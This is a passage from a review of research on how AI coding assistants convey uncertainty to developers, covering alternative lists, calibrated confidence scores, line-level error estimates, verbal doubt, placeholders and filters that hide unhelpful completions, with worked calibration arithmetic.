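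Participants who saw alternatives found more flaws on four tasks and fewer on three. In one of the three, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. Technical alternatives may have drawn attention away from a simple mistake, though with nine people in each group the gap could be chance. Where alternatives helped, the flaws people found weren't directly related to the alternatives shown. Virk and Liu suggest that the lists may have encouraged people to think harder in general, and they treat this as early evidence.

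HiLDe's alternatives differed because many of them were themselves the fix. Non-programmers reading about statistics are also very different from developers reading code. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing an alternative always helps.

### What the list can leave out

HiLDe's users did worse than baseline users on one kind of flaw. In the permitted-folder task, the program had to refuse any file outside `/safedir`. The obvious check, whether the path starts with `/safedir`, wrongly accepts `/safedir/../secrets`, which is outside the folder because `..` means "go up one folder". Participants often fixed this by choosing an alternative that used `os.path.abspath`, which works out where the `..` leads.

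The code was still vulnerable to symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. `abspath` doesn't follow links, so a link inside `/safedir` could still give access to a secret file outside it. The function `os.path.realpath` does follow them, but no participant used it with HiLDe. One participant using the baseline fixed the whole problem after reading outside documentation.

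The *HiLDe* paper doesn't report whether `realpath` ever appeared in the lists. If it didn't, the failure shows a limit of the design, since HiLDe can only offer continuations that the completion model considered fairly probable. A safe method that is rare in the training data may never make the list, and if none of the listed alternatives is important, the token won't be highlighted either. If `realpath` did appear, participants passed over it. In either case, participants may have stopped looking because `abspath`, with its security explanation, seemed like a complete answer.

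### Listing assumptions instead of tokens

Some important choices involve more than one token. For example, keeping login sessions in memory instead of a database can affect several functions. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that lists such decisions in ordinary language next to the code. It prompts a language model to identify every design decision that the request didn't require and to give a realistic alternative for each. For a request to build a login system, the list includes the assumption that MD5, an outdated and weak hash, is good enough for passwords. The developer can replace MD5 with the stronger bcrypt, and the tool then rewrites only the code that depends on that choice.

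Because this method doesn't use token probabilities, it could in principle show an alternative that the completion model had ranked very low. Finding the assumptions is the difficult part. Wu tested the tool on 180 vague programming requests with 676 known assumptions, using an F1 score, which combines the share of listed assumptions that are real with the share of real assumptions that are listed. The best setup scored 0.816 out of 1, but the best score was 0.66 on a stricter test in which the description also had to name the right decision. Only 3% of the requests involved a security assumption, so these averages are weak evidence about the cases where a missed assumption would do most harm. The scores also don't measure whether developers would make better decisions with the list.

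Agents make the problem worse because they settle many design questions before the developer sees any code. Polikarpova's slides give an example in which a programmer glances at an agent's plan for moving data to a new database, replies "Looks legit, go for it!", and gets a query that is almost right but expensive to run. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool by a team that includes three of HiLDe's four developers. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design instead of listing alternatives afterward. One example is whether a paper's authors should be able to see who reviewed it. Aporia gives an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. The programmer's answers go into an editable list, and the agent writes tests for each one before it changes the program.

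Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code for another, and both tools ran the same underlying model. Both tasks added features to a website for managing academic conferences. Afterwards, participants described the rules their program enforced without looking at the code, and the researchers checked these descriptions against what the program did. On average, 4.7% of the described rules were wrong with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the PDF of any paper.

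This is evidence of better understanding, which should help users decide whether to accept code, but the study didn't test whether participants would reject faulty code. It also didn't isolate the effect of the questions, because Aporia provided the editable list and the tests as well. Some participants answered the questions without much thought. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" and also added a rule about mentorship and funding that the program had no data to enforce.

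Six of the 14 participants were professional software engineers, compared with two of the 18 in the HiLDe study, but Kasibatla and colleagues don't report the professionals' results separately. No published study appears to have tested either tool with professionals alone, or on code they would have to maintain.

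## Confidence indicators in code editors, and whether they can be trusted

A confidence indicator is quicker to read than a list of alternatives. It might be a percentage beside a completion, a coloured dot, or a yellow band behind several lines. Most participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment disliked a single score for a whole completion, but designers can score smaller pieces of code and replace the number with a colour. The software still calculates a number to choose the colour, so the indicator can be no more accurate than that number.

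In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) used records of more than 24 million completions to check whether a model's confidence score predicted which completions developers would accept, and whether a statistical correction improved the predictions. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs. The researchers also asked designers and developers how an editor should display the confidence score.

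### Calibration in numbers

Suppose an indicator rates 100 suggestions. It gives 50 of them a 90% chance of being right, but only 35 (70%) are. It gives the other 50 a 60% chance, but only 20 (40%) are right. The indicator is badly calibrated because its ratings are 20 percentage points too high in both groups.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of this gap. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into groups by stated confidence, often ten equal ranges, and weight each group's gap by its share of the predictions:

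ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |actual frequency − average confidence|

Here that is 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.20.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual predictions, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the suggestion was right and 0 if it was wrong. A 90% rating has a squared error of 0.01 if the suggestion is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the indicator in the example scores 0.265.

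A Brier score means little without a comparison. Since 55 of the 100 suggestions were right, someone who knew only that could give every suggestion a 55% chance of being right and score 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.248. The Brier skill score is the indicator's proportional improvement over this baseline: 1 − (indicator's score / baseline score). Zero means no improvement, and a negative value means the indicator did worse.

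| Indicator | Rating for first 50 | Rating for other 50 | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.265 | −0.07 |
| Corrected | 70% | 40% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Same for everything | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.248 | 0 |

The last indicator is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help developers decide which suggestions to check. A low ECE is therefore a good sign only when the skill score is above zero.

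### How Platt scaling corrects a score

Platt scaling is a common way to correct miscalibrated confidence. It puts the raw confidence c through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wc + b))

The number w controls how strongly the result depends on the raw confidence, and b shifts all the results up or down. Software sets both to fit earlier suggestions with known outcomes.

For the overconfident indicator in the table, w = 4.18 and b = −2.91 work well. A raw confidence of 0.9 gives wc + b = 0.852, so p = 1 / (1 + e^−0.852) ≈ 0.70. A raw confidence of 0.75 gives about 0.56, and 0.6 gives about 0.40.

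As long as w is positive, the curve keeps the suggestions in the same order, so a faulty suggestion that scores higher than a sound one before correction will still score higher afterward. Platt scaling can make the percentages more accurate, but it adds no information about which code is good.

### What happened across 24 million completions

The records came from 759,983 devices between January and July 2025 and covered Java, Python and Kotlin. The completions came from Mellum-4b, a small code model made by JetBrains, which employs two of the seven researchers. Developers accepted 26% of the completions.

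Koohestani and colleagues calculated confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.73, the fourth root of their product. The researchers fitted a general correction to a separate collection of 20,039 code examples with some lines removed, counting a completion as good if it resembled the missing code. They then tested the correction on the developers' records.

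| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| General correction | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| Correction for each person | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| Correction for each person and project | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The general correction made the percentages more realistic, cutting the calibration error by more than two-thirds, but they predicted acceptance no better than answering "26%" every time, which would score 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192. This explains the apparent contradiction in the paper between the finding that calibration improves reliability and the finding that on average it doesn't. The improvement in calibration was also uneven. In the worst confidence range, the gap between predicted and actual acceptance fell only from 49.5 to 46.5 points.

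Separate corrections for each programming language didn't help consistently. Python's skill score rose from −0.018 to −0.005, but Java's fell from −0.006 to −0.022.

Each personal correction started from the general one and changed as the developer accepted or dismissed more completions. It was always tested on a new batch of completions before that batch was used to update it. The Brier score fell from 0.195 to 0.166, but much of this drop probably reflects differences in people's habits. Someone who accepts 5% of completions is easy to predict without knowing anything about the code. The skill score compares each correction with a running estimate of the acceptance rate, and by that measure the average improvement was only 2%. The improvement varied widely between people (a standard deviation of 0.107), so for many of them the correction must have predicted worse than the running estimate.

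Personal corrections worked better with more data, with an average skill of 0.009 for the least active users and 0.024 for the most active. Splitting the data further by project was risky, as skill was −0.040 with little activity and 0.012 with a lot. Koohestani and colleagues suggest leaving confidence uncorrected for new users and switching to a personal correction once they have enough data.

These findings cover one small model and one way of calculating confidence. A larger model, or a score that doesn't average over every token, might do better. But the result is a warning against displaying a completion tool's corrected probabilities as a guide to which suggestions to accept.

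### Acceptance is not correctness

The researchers tested the score against what developers accepted, so even a perfect score would not reliably show whether code was correct. Developers accept faulty code, sometimes because they plan to fix it, and dismiss sound code, sometimes because they have thought of another way to write it. The researchers acknowledge both reasons.

The hypothetical developer in the first section accepted 90% of sound suggestions and 80% of faulty ones. A perfectly calibrated acceptance indicator that could distinguish the two kinds would show those same percentages, and a traffic-light display would probably show both as green. The indicator would accurately predict what the developer does, but it would encourage them to keep accepting faulty suggestions, which it was supposed to correct.

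Personal corrections could make this worse. If a developer accepts nearly every suggestion, the software learns to show high confidence in nearly all of them, which gives the developer another reason to accept. This loop couldn't appear in the study because the developers never saw the scores.

Predicted acceptance is still a reasonable basis for deciding whether to show a completion, since unwanted suggestions are annoying even when the code is correct. A limitation signal needs to predict something else, such as whether the code passes tests or whether a particular line needs repair. Koohestani and colleagues note that earlier studies predicting test results reported higher skill scores than theirs.

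### Estimating which lines are wrong

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* uses repairs to label which lines of generated code are wrong. The researchers gave 1,775 programming problems to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller open model. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass, and the lines affected by that change counted as wrong. When no repair worked, the researchers used the differences from a reference solution if they had one.

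The researchers then compared several ways to estimate the chance that each line was correct. One used the lowest token probability in the line. Another generated five more solutions and measured how much of the line reappeared in them. A third asked the model to rate its own lines from 0 to 1. The researchers also trained probes, small add-on networks that estimate correctness from the internal values a language model computes as it processes the code. These values came from Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so they could use a small model to check GPT-4o's code without access to GPT-4o's internals.

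These are the results for lines written by GPT-4o, after Platt scaling:

| Method | ECE, all problems | Skill, all problems | Skill, GitHub functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with five more solutions | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Model's rating of its own lines | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe using the 0.5B model | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe using the 7B model | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

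Token probability had the lowest calibration error but almost no skill. After scaling, it gave nearly every line the same rating, like a useless indicator that always shows 55%. The researchers call this "bucket collapse".

The last column matters most for ordinary development because its problems came from popular GitHub projects rather than short exercises. GPT-4o solved only 24% of them. Agreement with other solutions held up best on these problems. GPT-4o's ratings of its own lines, which had worked well on short exercises, were nearly useless. The probes also did much worse, but the researchers had trained them without any GitHub functions for this test, and more varied training might help.

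Most methods were worse at judging single tokens than whole lines. On the full set of GPT-4o's solutions, token-level skill ranged from 0.02 for token probability to 0.17 for the larger probe. Even the best line-level score, 0.22, leaves most of the baseline forecast's error, so a display based on it would often flag correct lines and miss faulty ones.

### Confidence in repairs to existing code

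When a model revises existing code, much of its output is routine. It might give almost every token a probability near 100% and lower probabilities only to tokens in the one change that matters, so an average over all the tokens hides the uncertainty there.

In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lowest token probability is a better guide. They ran 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 777 bugs, 1,041 security flaws and 900 code review comments.

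On the bugs, the lowest probability separated correct and incorrect repairs much more clearly than the averages did. After Platt scaling, its ECE was between 0.04 and 0.07, counting only exact matches with the human repair as correct. The averages sometimes had an equally low ECE, but only because they gave nearly every repair a similar rating. They used at most three of the ten confidence ranges, while the lowest probability used between five and nine, so a traffic light based on the averages would rarely change colour.

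The results for security flaws were less useful than their calibration errors suggest. In one test, a repair counted as correct if it resolved a security checker's warning without causing new ones. The lowest probability had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.07 for the models where its values didn't all fall in a single range. But Qwen2.5-72B passed this test 70.2% of the time, so the lazy forecast would score 0.702 × 0.298 ≈ 0.21, the same as the model's scaled confidence. By contrast, CodeLlama-70B's confidence in its bug repairs scored 0.20 against a lazy forecast of 0.24, an improvement of about 17%.

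The usefulness of a confidence score also depends on what counts as a correct fix. The models matched the human security fix in only 4% to 12% of cases, but 40% to 73% of their repairs passed the checker. A score calibrated to exact matches would look far too pessimistic to a developer who only wants the warning to go away, while one calibrated to the checker could be high for code with faults that the checker doesn't test for.

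Code review comments were the hardest to calibrate, with errors of up to 0.21 for exact matches. Comments often allow several good answers, and a low probability may only reflect that. Lin and colleagues improved some results by grouping similar revisions and fitting a separate Platt curve to each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.07 when a revision counted as correct if it brought the code closer to the human version. But the Brier score fell only from 0.23 to 0.22, so most of the gain was in how closely the percentages matched actual success rates.

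### Running several versions of the same program

Token probabilities depend on how a program is written, but two programs can look alike and do opposite things, or look different and do the same thing. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, measured a model's uncertainty by asking it for 100 versions of the same program and running each on up to 20 inputs. Half the inputs were edge cases, such as zero or an empty list, and a language model supplied the rest. The method doesn't need the correct outputs because it only checks whether the versions behave alike.

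For each pair of programs, the software calculates the share of inputs on which they behaved identically. It puts these shares in a table and computes the table's eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how the programs cluster. When the programs fall into completely separate groups, each eigenvalue, divided by the number of programs, is simply one group's share of the total. The uncertainty score is:

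U = −Σ λₖ ln λₖ / ln N

Here λₖ is one of these shares and N is the number of programs. With four programs that all behave alike, U is 0. If three behave alike and one differs on every input, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and U is about 0.41. If the programs form two matching pairs that differ from each other on every input, U is 0.5. If all four differ from one another on every input, U is 1.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini and several open models with about 7 billion parameters, on four sets of tasks: completing functions, writing short programs, fixing bugs and translating code. Uncertainty scores usually fell as the share of correct programs rose, with rank correlations from −0.50 to −0.99, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. The method produces part of this correlation automatically. Correct programs for the same task tend to behave alike, so a task with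 mostly correct versions gets a low uncertainty score.

A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Code-MUE scored between 0.54 and 0.92, and average token probabilities between 0.33 and 0.62. But "success" meant that at least one of the 100 versions passed the tests, whereas a developer usually sees one version and needs to know whether it works.

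Generating 100 versions is also slow. Generating five took about a seventh of the time, but lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64 in Ren and colleagues' sensitivity test. Generating 25 took about 40% of the time and gave an AUROC of 0.77. Using 25 might suit a coding agent that works in the background, but the delay would be hard to tolerate in an inline completion. The method also requires a safe, isolated environment for running the code, and is easier to apply to single functions than to changes across a whole project.

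### When the model is confident and wrong

Agreement between versions doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. One task asked for the even digits between two numbers, which can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B kept writing programs that returned even numbers, including 10 and 12. Its uncertainty score was 0.05, yet none of its programs passed the tests. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on many more programs for finding even numbers than even digits.

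Such failures also limit scores that don't involve running the code. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 such scores on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores used token probabilities, differences between several versions of the code, and a language model's judgement of the code. On two sets of short Python problems, the best score for each model had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no score was best in every case.

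In one example, a program compared only neighbouring items in a list when it should have compared every pair. Its average token confidence was about the same as a correct program's. Each line followed plausibly from the one before, but the overall method was wrong.

The usual remedies didn't reliably solve this. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that calibration made the probabilities more realistic, but still little better than the average pass rate at predicting whether code would pass. Telling the models they could decline to answer didn't reliably make them decline when they were wrong, and training models to follow instructions could raise their confidence in failing code. The researchers also found differences between correct and incorrect programs in the models' internal values, which fits the probes' success on familiar kinds of problem.

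These models are small, and current frontier models would solve many of the same problems. The mistakes frontier models still make wouldn't necessarily be easier to detect. If a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of the rest may be misunderstandings like the one about even digits.

### What developers ask for, and what changes their decisions

For the design part of their study, Koohestani and colleagues held 90-minute sessions with three professional designers, who recommended familiar visual signals, little clutter and details on demand. The researchers then interviewed five developers, who preferred signals that covered several lines, wanted explanations more than scores, and wanted to set the thresholds themselves.

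The researchers turned these ideas into two pictures. One showed a completion with a yellow mark and a note that appeared when the user pointed at it. The other showed a panel of generated code with the less reliable lines in yellow. They sent the pictures to 153 professional developers. Of the 148 whose answers the paper reports, 76 preferred the panel, 55 preferred the completion and 17 rejected both. Each design had a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5.

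The survey didn't include a numerical design, so it doesn't show the clear preference for colours over numbers that the paper reports. That preference comes from the five interviews, and participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment also disliked exact percentages. The survey shows only that about half of the respondents preferred one coloured picture to another, and the two pictures differed in both where the signal appeared and how it looked.

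Developers also want more than a better colour scheme. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they struggled to form the right expectations of an assistant, configure it and check its suggestions. A confidence mark on a line of code helps mainly with checking. The researchers then asked developers about designs that showed how well the assistant performed, let users set preferences, or gave clues to how the model had produced a suggestion.

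None of this measures decisions, and the survey included no question about what the editor should mark. The best evidence on decisions is still the highlighting experiment, in which marks based on programmers' edits changed behaviour much more than identical-looking marks based on the model's probabilities.

Developers have used three of the signals discussed so far in experiments. The highlighting study showed them raw token probability and edit probability, and HiLDe combined token uncertainty with a second model's judgement. Developers have seen calibrated completion confidence only as still pictures. The results for line-level estimates, repair confidence, Code-MUE and the 17 scores come from offline comparisons with tests, checkers or reference code. The coding agent Devin shows users coloured confidence ratings, but these are the agent's own assessments of its work.

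A useful experiment would give three groups of developers a mix of correct and faulty code, with yellow marks that look the same but are placed differently for each group. The first group's marks would be based on predicted acceptance, the second's on estimated errors, and the third's would be random. If developers caught no more faults with the error estimates than with random marks, a more attractive display would be unlikely to help.

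## Assistants that state doubt, ask a question or leave a gap

An assistant can use a yellow mark to flag code that may be wrong, leaving the developer to decide what to do about it. When its uncertainty is high, it can also ask a question before starting work, state its doubt in words, leave out the part it would have had to guess, or show nothing.

### Devin's coloured ratings

Devin is a coding agent made by Cognition. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), a May 2025 update made Devin rate its confidence as green, yellow or red. The rating appears at the start of a session, after Devin makes a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks clarifying questions, and the developer's answers can raise it. Devin also waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan, and otherwise goes ahead without it.

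The rating is therefore a limitation signal that also controls an uncertainty prompt. Prompting only on doubtful plans should habituate developers less than prompting on every plan. But Devin doesn't pause on a bad plan it has rated green, so the developer is least likely to step in when the agent is confident and wrong. The model that kept confusing even digits with even numbers would probably have rated itself green. Developers can still tell Devin to wait for approval every time.

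Cognition reports that a merged pull request was twice as likely after a green rating as after a red one. It gives no sample size or merge rates, so the rates could be 80% and 40%, or 10% and 5%. A merged change isn't necessarily correct. The rating may also have affected the outcome, since a developer who sees red might give up sooner or read the code more critically.

This is evidence that the rating predicts something, but it doesn't show whether the rating changes what developers do. To find out, Cognition could calculate the rating in every session but hide the colour in a random half, while Devin asks questions in the same way in all of them. The questions have to stay the same because the answers give the agent information it lacked. Cognition describes vague requests as one of the biggest obstacles to successful sessions, so the questions could improve the code even if developers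 became no better at judging it.

Teams can also rate a list of tasks before starting any of them, then give Devin only those with the highest ratings. This may be the most practical use of the colours, but it only helps teams decide what to delegate. A green rating on a task is little evidence that any particular line of the finished change is correct.

### Doubt in words

The best-known experiment on verbal doubt comes from outside programming. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, which were adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could also follow the links in the answers or search the web.

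One group saw AI answers with no expression of doubt, and another had no AI. For the other two groups, half the answers began with doubt, worded in the first person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and impersonally for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt was unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

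The table shows how often each group's final answer matched the AI's. For the group without AI, a match means people reached the same answer on their own.

| Group | Matched right answers | Matched wrong answers | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points | 67.9% |
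| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points | 74.2% |

First-person doubt lowered overall agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy by about nine points. Both changes were statistically significant, while the smaller effects of impersonal doubt were not. The analysis that separated right answers from wrong ones was exploratory, so the gaps it found are less certain than the overall accuracy result.

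Random doubt probably improved discrimination because it made people check the answers. When an answer began with first-person doubt, 34.1% of participants said they had used their own web search, compared with 23.0% when it didn't. The search results could help them tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the doubt itself couldn't. A developer could check by running the code or reading the documentation.

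Random doubt looked useful partly because the AI was wrong half the time. In the group shown impersonal doubt, participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 32.8% without the doubtful phrase to 48.0% with it, but their accuracy when the AI was right fell from 94.8% to 83.1%. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 × 11.7 − 0.1 × 15.2 ≈ 9 points. With the figures for first-person doubt, the loss would be about 2 points. These rough calculations rest on uncertain estimates, but they suggest that an assistant that is usually right needs to express doubt mainly when it is wrong, which requires good calibration.

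Even when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants did no better than those who had no AI. They were also less willing to use the system in future than participants who saw plain answers (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). Some may have treated a lack of doubt as reassurance. One wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) shows that displaying uncertainty can also discourage checking. When uncertainty was marked on the relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's uncertainty information instead. Marking it on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. Neither this experiment nor the one by Kim and colleagues involved code, and their results conflict enough that it would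 be unwise to assume any particular effect on developers.

Developers can often test code within seconds, which makes doubt about code easier to act on than doubt about a yes-or-no answer. But a code change may be 200 lines long, and "I'm not sure" in front of it doesn't identify what to test.

A coding agent can report a specific gap, such as tests it didn't run or a function it left unfinished. This is more useful than general doubt because it tells the developer what remains to be done, and a record of the agent's commands can often confirm it. But if an agent usually reports skipped tests, developers may assume the tests ran when it doesn't mention them, which makes the few unreported cases easier to miss. The surrounding software could therefore show which tests ran since the last edit, rather than relying on the model to report it. Measuring how often models report such gaps wouldn't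 be enough to judge the value of these reports, because readers may not act on them.

### Finding the uncertain part by comparing versions

To leave a gap, an assistant must first find the part of the code it is least sure about. *R-U-SURE?*, by Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, presents a method that generates 31 completions and treats each one as something the programmer might want to write. It picks the most probable completion as the suggestion, compares it with the whole set, and labels its parts "sure" or "unsure".

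The labels are meant to be as useful as possible on average across the 31 versions. In a simplified form of the scoring, a token labeled sure earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 1 point if they delete it. A token labeled unsure earns 0.7 points if kept, because the programmer has to check it, and loses 0.3 points if deleted, because the warning makes the error easier to fix.

If the programmer will keep a token with probability q, its expected scores are:

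Sure: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Unsure: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

The unsure label scores higher when q is below 0.7. Suppose a token fits 20 of the 31 versions, or 65%. Labelling it sure would score 0.29 and labelling it unsure would score 0.35, so the method marks it. If the token fits 25 versions, the scores are 0.61 and 0.51, and it stays unmarked. The full method also keeps the marks consistent with the program's structure. It can mark a space between two tokens where code may be missing, which ordinary highlights can't do.

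Comparing whole versions can catch errors that generation probability misses, such as the stray `end` in the highlighting experiment, if most of the 31 versions are in proper Python. Like Code-MUE, the method would miss a mistake that most versions shared.

Johnson and colleagues tested the marks on 45,000 examples made from existing code files in four languages. They hid part of each file and checked whether the marks fell where the suggestion differed from the original. The method's F1 score was 72.1 out of 100, compared with 64.4 for the best method based on token probabilities. No programmers took part, and the test counted any difference from the original as an edit, even if the suggested code would have worked.

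### When a guess is worth showing

An assistant can leave an uncertain part of its code blank instead of marking it. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes inserting a placeholder wherever the model would otherwise guess poorly. For example, the assistant could suggest `for i in range(___):` and let the developer press Tab to jump to the gap and fill in the limit.

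Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent analysed more than 3 million interactions with a completion tool. In 61% of cases, developers either edited a suggestion after accepting it or rejected it and then wrote something more than 80% similar. This suggests that many completions are mostly right but wrong in a few places. Developers also edit working code, though, so some of the suggestions in that 61% may have contained no errors.

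Whether a model should guess or leave a gap depends on which would take the developer less time on average. Suppose the model is writing the `timeout = 30` line from the first section, with a 40% chance that `30` is what the developer wants. Filling in a gap would take 4 seconds, while noticing, deleting and replacing a wrong guess would take 10. A right guess would take no time, so guessing would take an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 seconds, which is 2 seconds longer than filling in the gap.

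In general, the gap is better when:

p < 1 − (cost of filling the gap / cost of correcting a wrong guess)

Here p is the chance that the guess is right. In the example, the threshold is 1 − 4/10 = 60%.

The rule rests on the assumptions that reading a right guess takes no time and that developers notice every wrong one. The second assumption matters more. Suppose a wrong guess takes 10 seconds when the developer notices it and 10 minutes of later work when they don't, and they miss 5% of wrong guesses. A wrong guess then takes an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 600 = 39.5 seconds, so a guess is worth showing only if it has at least about a 90% chance of being right. A tool designed only to save keystrokes will guess too often in code where mistakes are easy to miss.

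The paper also derives an entropy threshold, which would be 0.74 bits for times of 4 and 10 seconds. According to the paper, a gap is better whenever entropy is above the threshold, but this doesn't hold in general. Suppose a model gives one token a 90% chance and splits the other 10% evenly among 1,000 others. The entropy is about 1.5 bits, above the threshold, yet the guess is clearly better than a gap. The derivation assumes that the leading candidates are about equally likely, and the paper acknowledges that real probabilities are much less even.

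### Training a model to leave gaps

Zhu and colleagues found that replacing tokens with gaps whenever their probability or entropy crossed a fixed threshold brought no net benefit, because badly placed gaps cancelled out the gains from good ones. They therefore trained models on real edits, using 5,000 suggestions that users had left unchanged and 10,000 in which a placeholder replaced each part that users had changed. A second training stage rewarded the models for keeping the expected editing effort low.

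The paper reports that its training reduced the difference between suggestions and the code users ended up with by 19% to 50% across 11 models. Most of the improvement may come from learning from users' edits rather than from the gaps. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 60.8 before training. Training on users' final code without gaps lowered it to 39.3, training with gaps lowered it to 37.7, and the second stage lowered it to 36.4.

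A test with real users gave more encouraging results. It covered 1.8 million interactions, a third of them with the gap-leaving model.

| Average per completion | Ordinary model | Model that leaves gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Editing actions | 4.89 | 3.06 |
| Seconds spent reading and editing | 3.28 | 2.26 |
| Length in tokens | 11.1 | 12.5 |

Saving a second per completion adds up for a developer who sees hundreds a day. Some of the saving may come from training on users' edits rather than from the gaps, if the ordinary model didn't have that training. The test measured effort, not errors, so the results don't show whether developers let fewer errors through. They may have spent less time reading because the code was easier to check, or because they checked it less.

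A gap has an advantage over a highlight because code with a gap usually won't run until someone fills it in. The gap is therefore both a limitation signal and an uncertainty prompt. However, developers may fill it with the first number that comes to mind. A model that learns from users' edits also shares the main weakness of edit probability, since it won't learn to leave gaps where people overlook mistakes.

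### Suggestions that never appear

An assistant can also say nothing when a suggestion seems unlikely to help. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when an inline completion costs more time than it saves. The developer always spends time reading it and may have to wait for it. If they accept it, they save the difference between writing the code themselves and editing the suggestion. Showing it is worthwhile only when:

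chance of acceptance > (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

If reading takes 3 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10, the chance of acceptance has to be above 4/20, or 20%.

In practice, the researchers couldn't predict these times well. Their best estimate of reading time was little better than assuming the same typical time for every suggestion, so they predicted only the chance of acceptance and hid suggestions below a cutoff. Their filter has two stages, and the first can decide from the existing code and the developer's recent behaviour, before the model generates anything.

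Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter on two weeks of GitHub Copilot records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. One setting would have hidden 253 of every 1,000 suggestions. Programmers had rejected 94.7% of those and accepted the other 13 or so. A stricter setting would have hidden 529 of every 1,000, including about 46 that programmers had accepted, or a fifth of all accepted suggestions.

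The paper estimates that the stricter filter would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but says this is probably too high. Its figures imply about 38%, since 179 of the 471 suggestions still shown had been accepted. Either way, the rate would rise without any programmer making a different decision, because the filter removes suggestions they had mostly rejected. A higher acceptance rate after a company installs such a filter is therefore not evidence that developers are judging code better.

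The researchers warn against making acceptance the target. When they used predicted acceptance to choose how much of a correct solution to show, with at least one line already written, the top choice was often a very short fragment, and in at least 40 of 164 problems it was a single token. A short fragment is easy to accept because it contains little that could be wrong, but it also saves little work.

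A more recent filter shows that acceptance can have little to do with the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 66,000 interactions from 113 developers at a large technology company. Its filter predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion with 97.3% accuracy on later records. Developers rejected about 90% of those suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been about 90% accurate. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the filter was 92.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. It would still have hidden about 14% of the suggestions that developers accepted.

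None of the filter's 12 inputs describes the suggestion itself. The two most important are the code editor's version and the share of suggestions the developer accepted over the previous week. The rest are averages and counts for the developer or project, such as usual suggestion length. A correct suggestion and a dangerous one made to the same developer at the same moment would therefore get the same score. Jiang and colleagues present the filter as a way to reduce interruptions, and these inputs may suit that purpose. But like the personal corrections to confidence scores, the filter would do little to restrain a developer who accepts almost everything.

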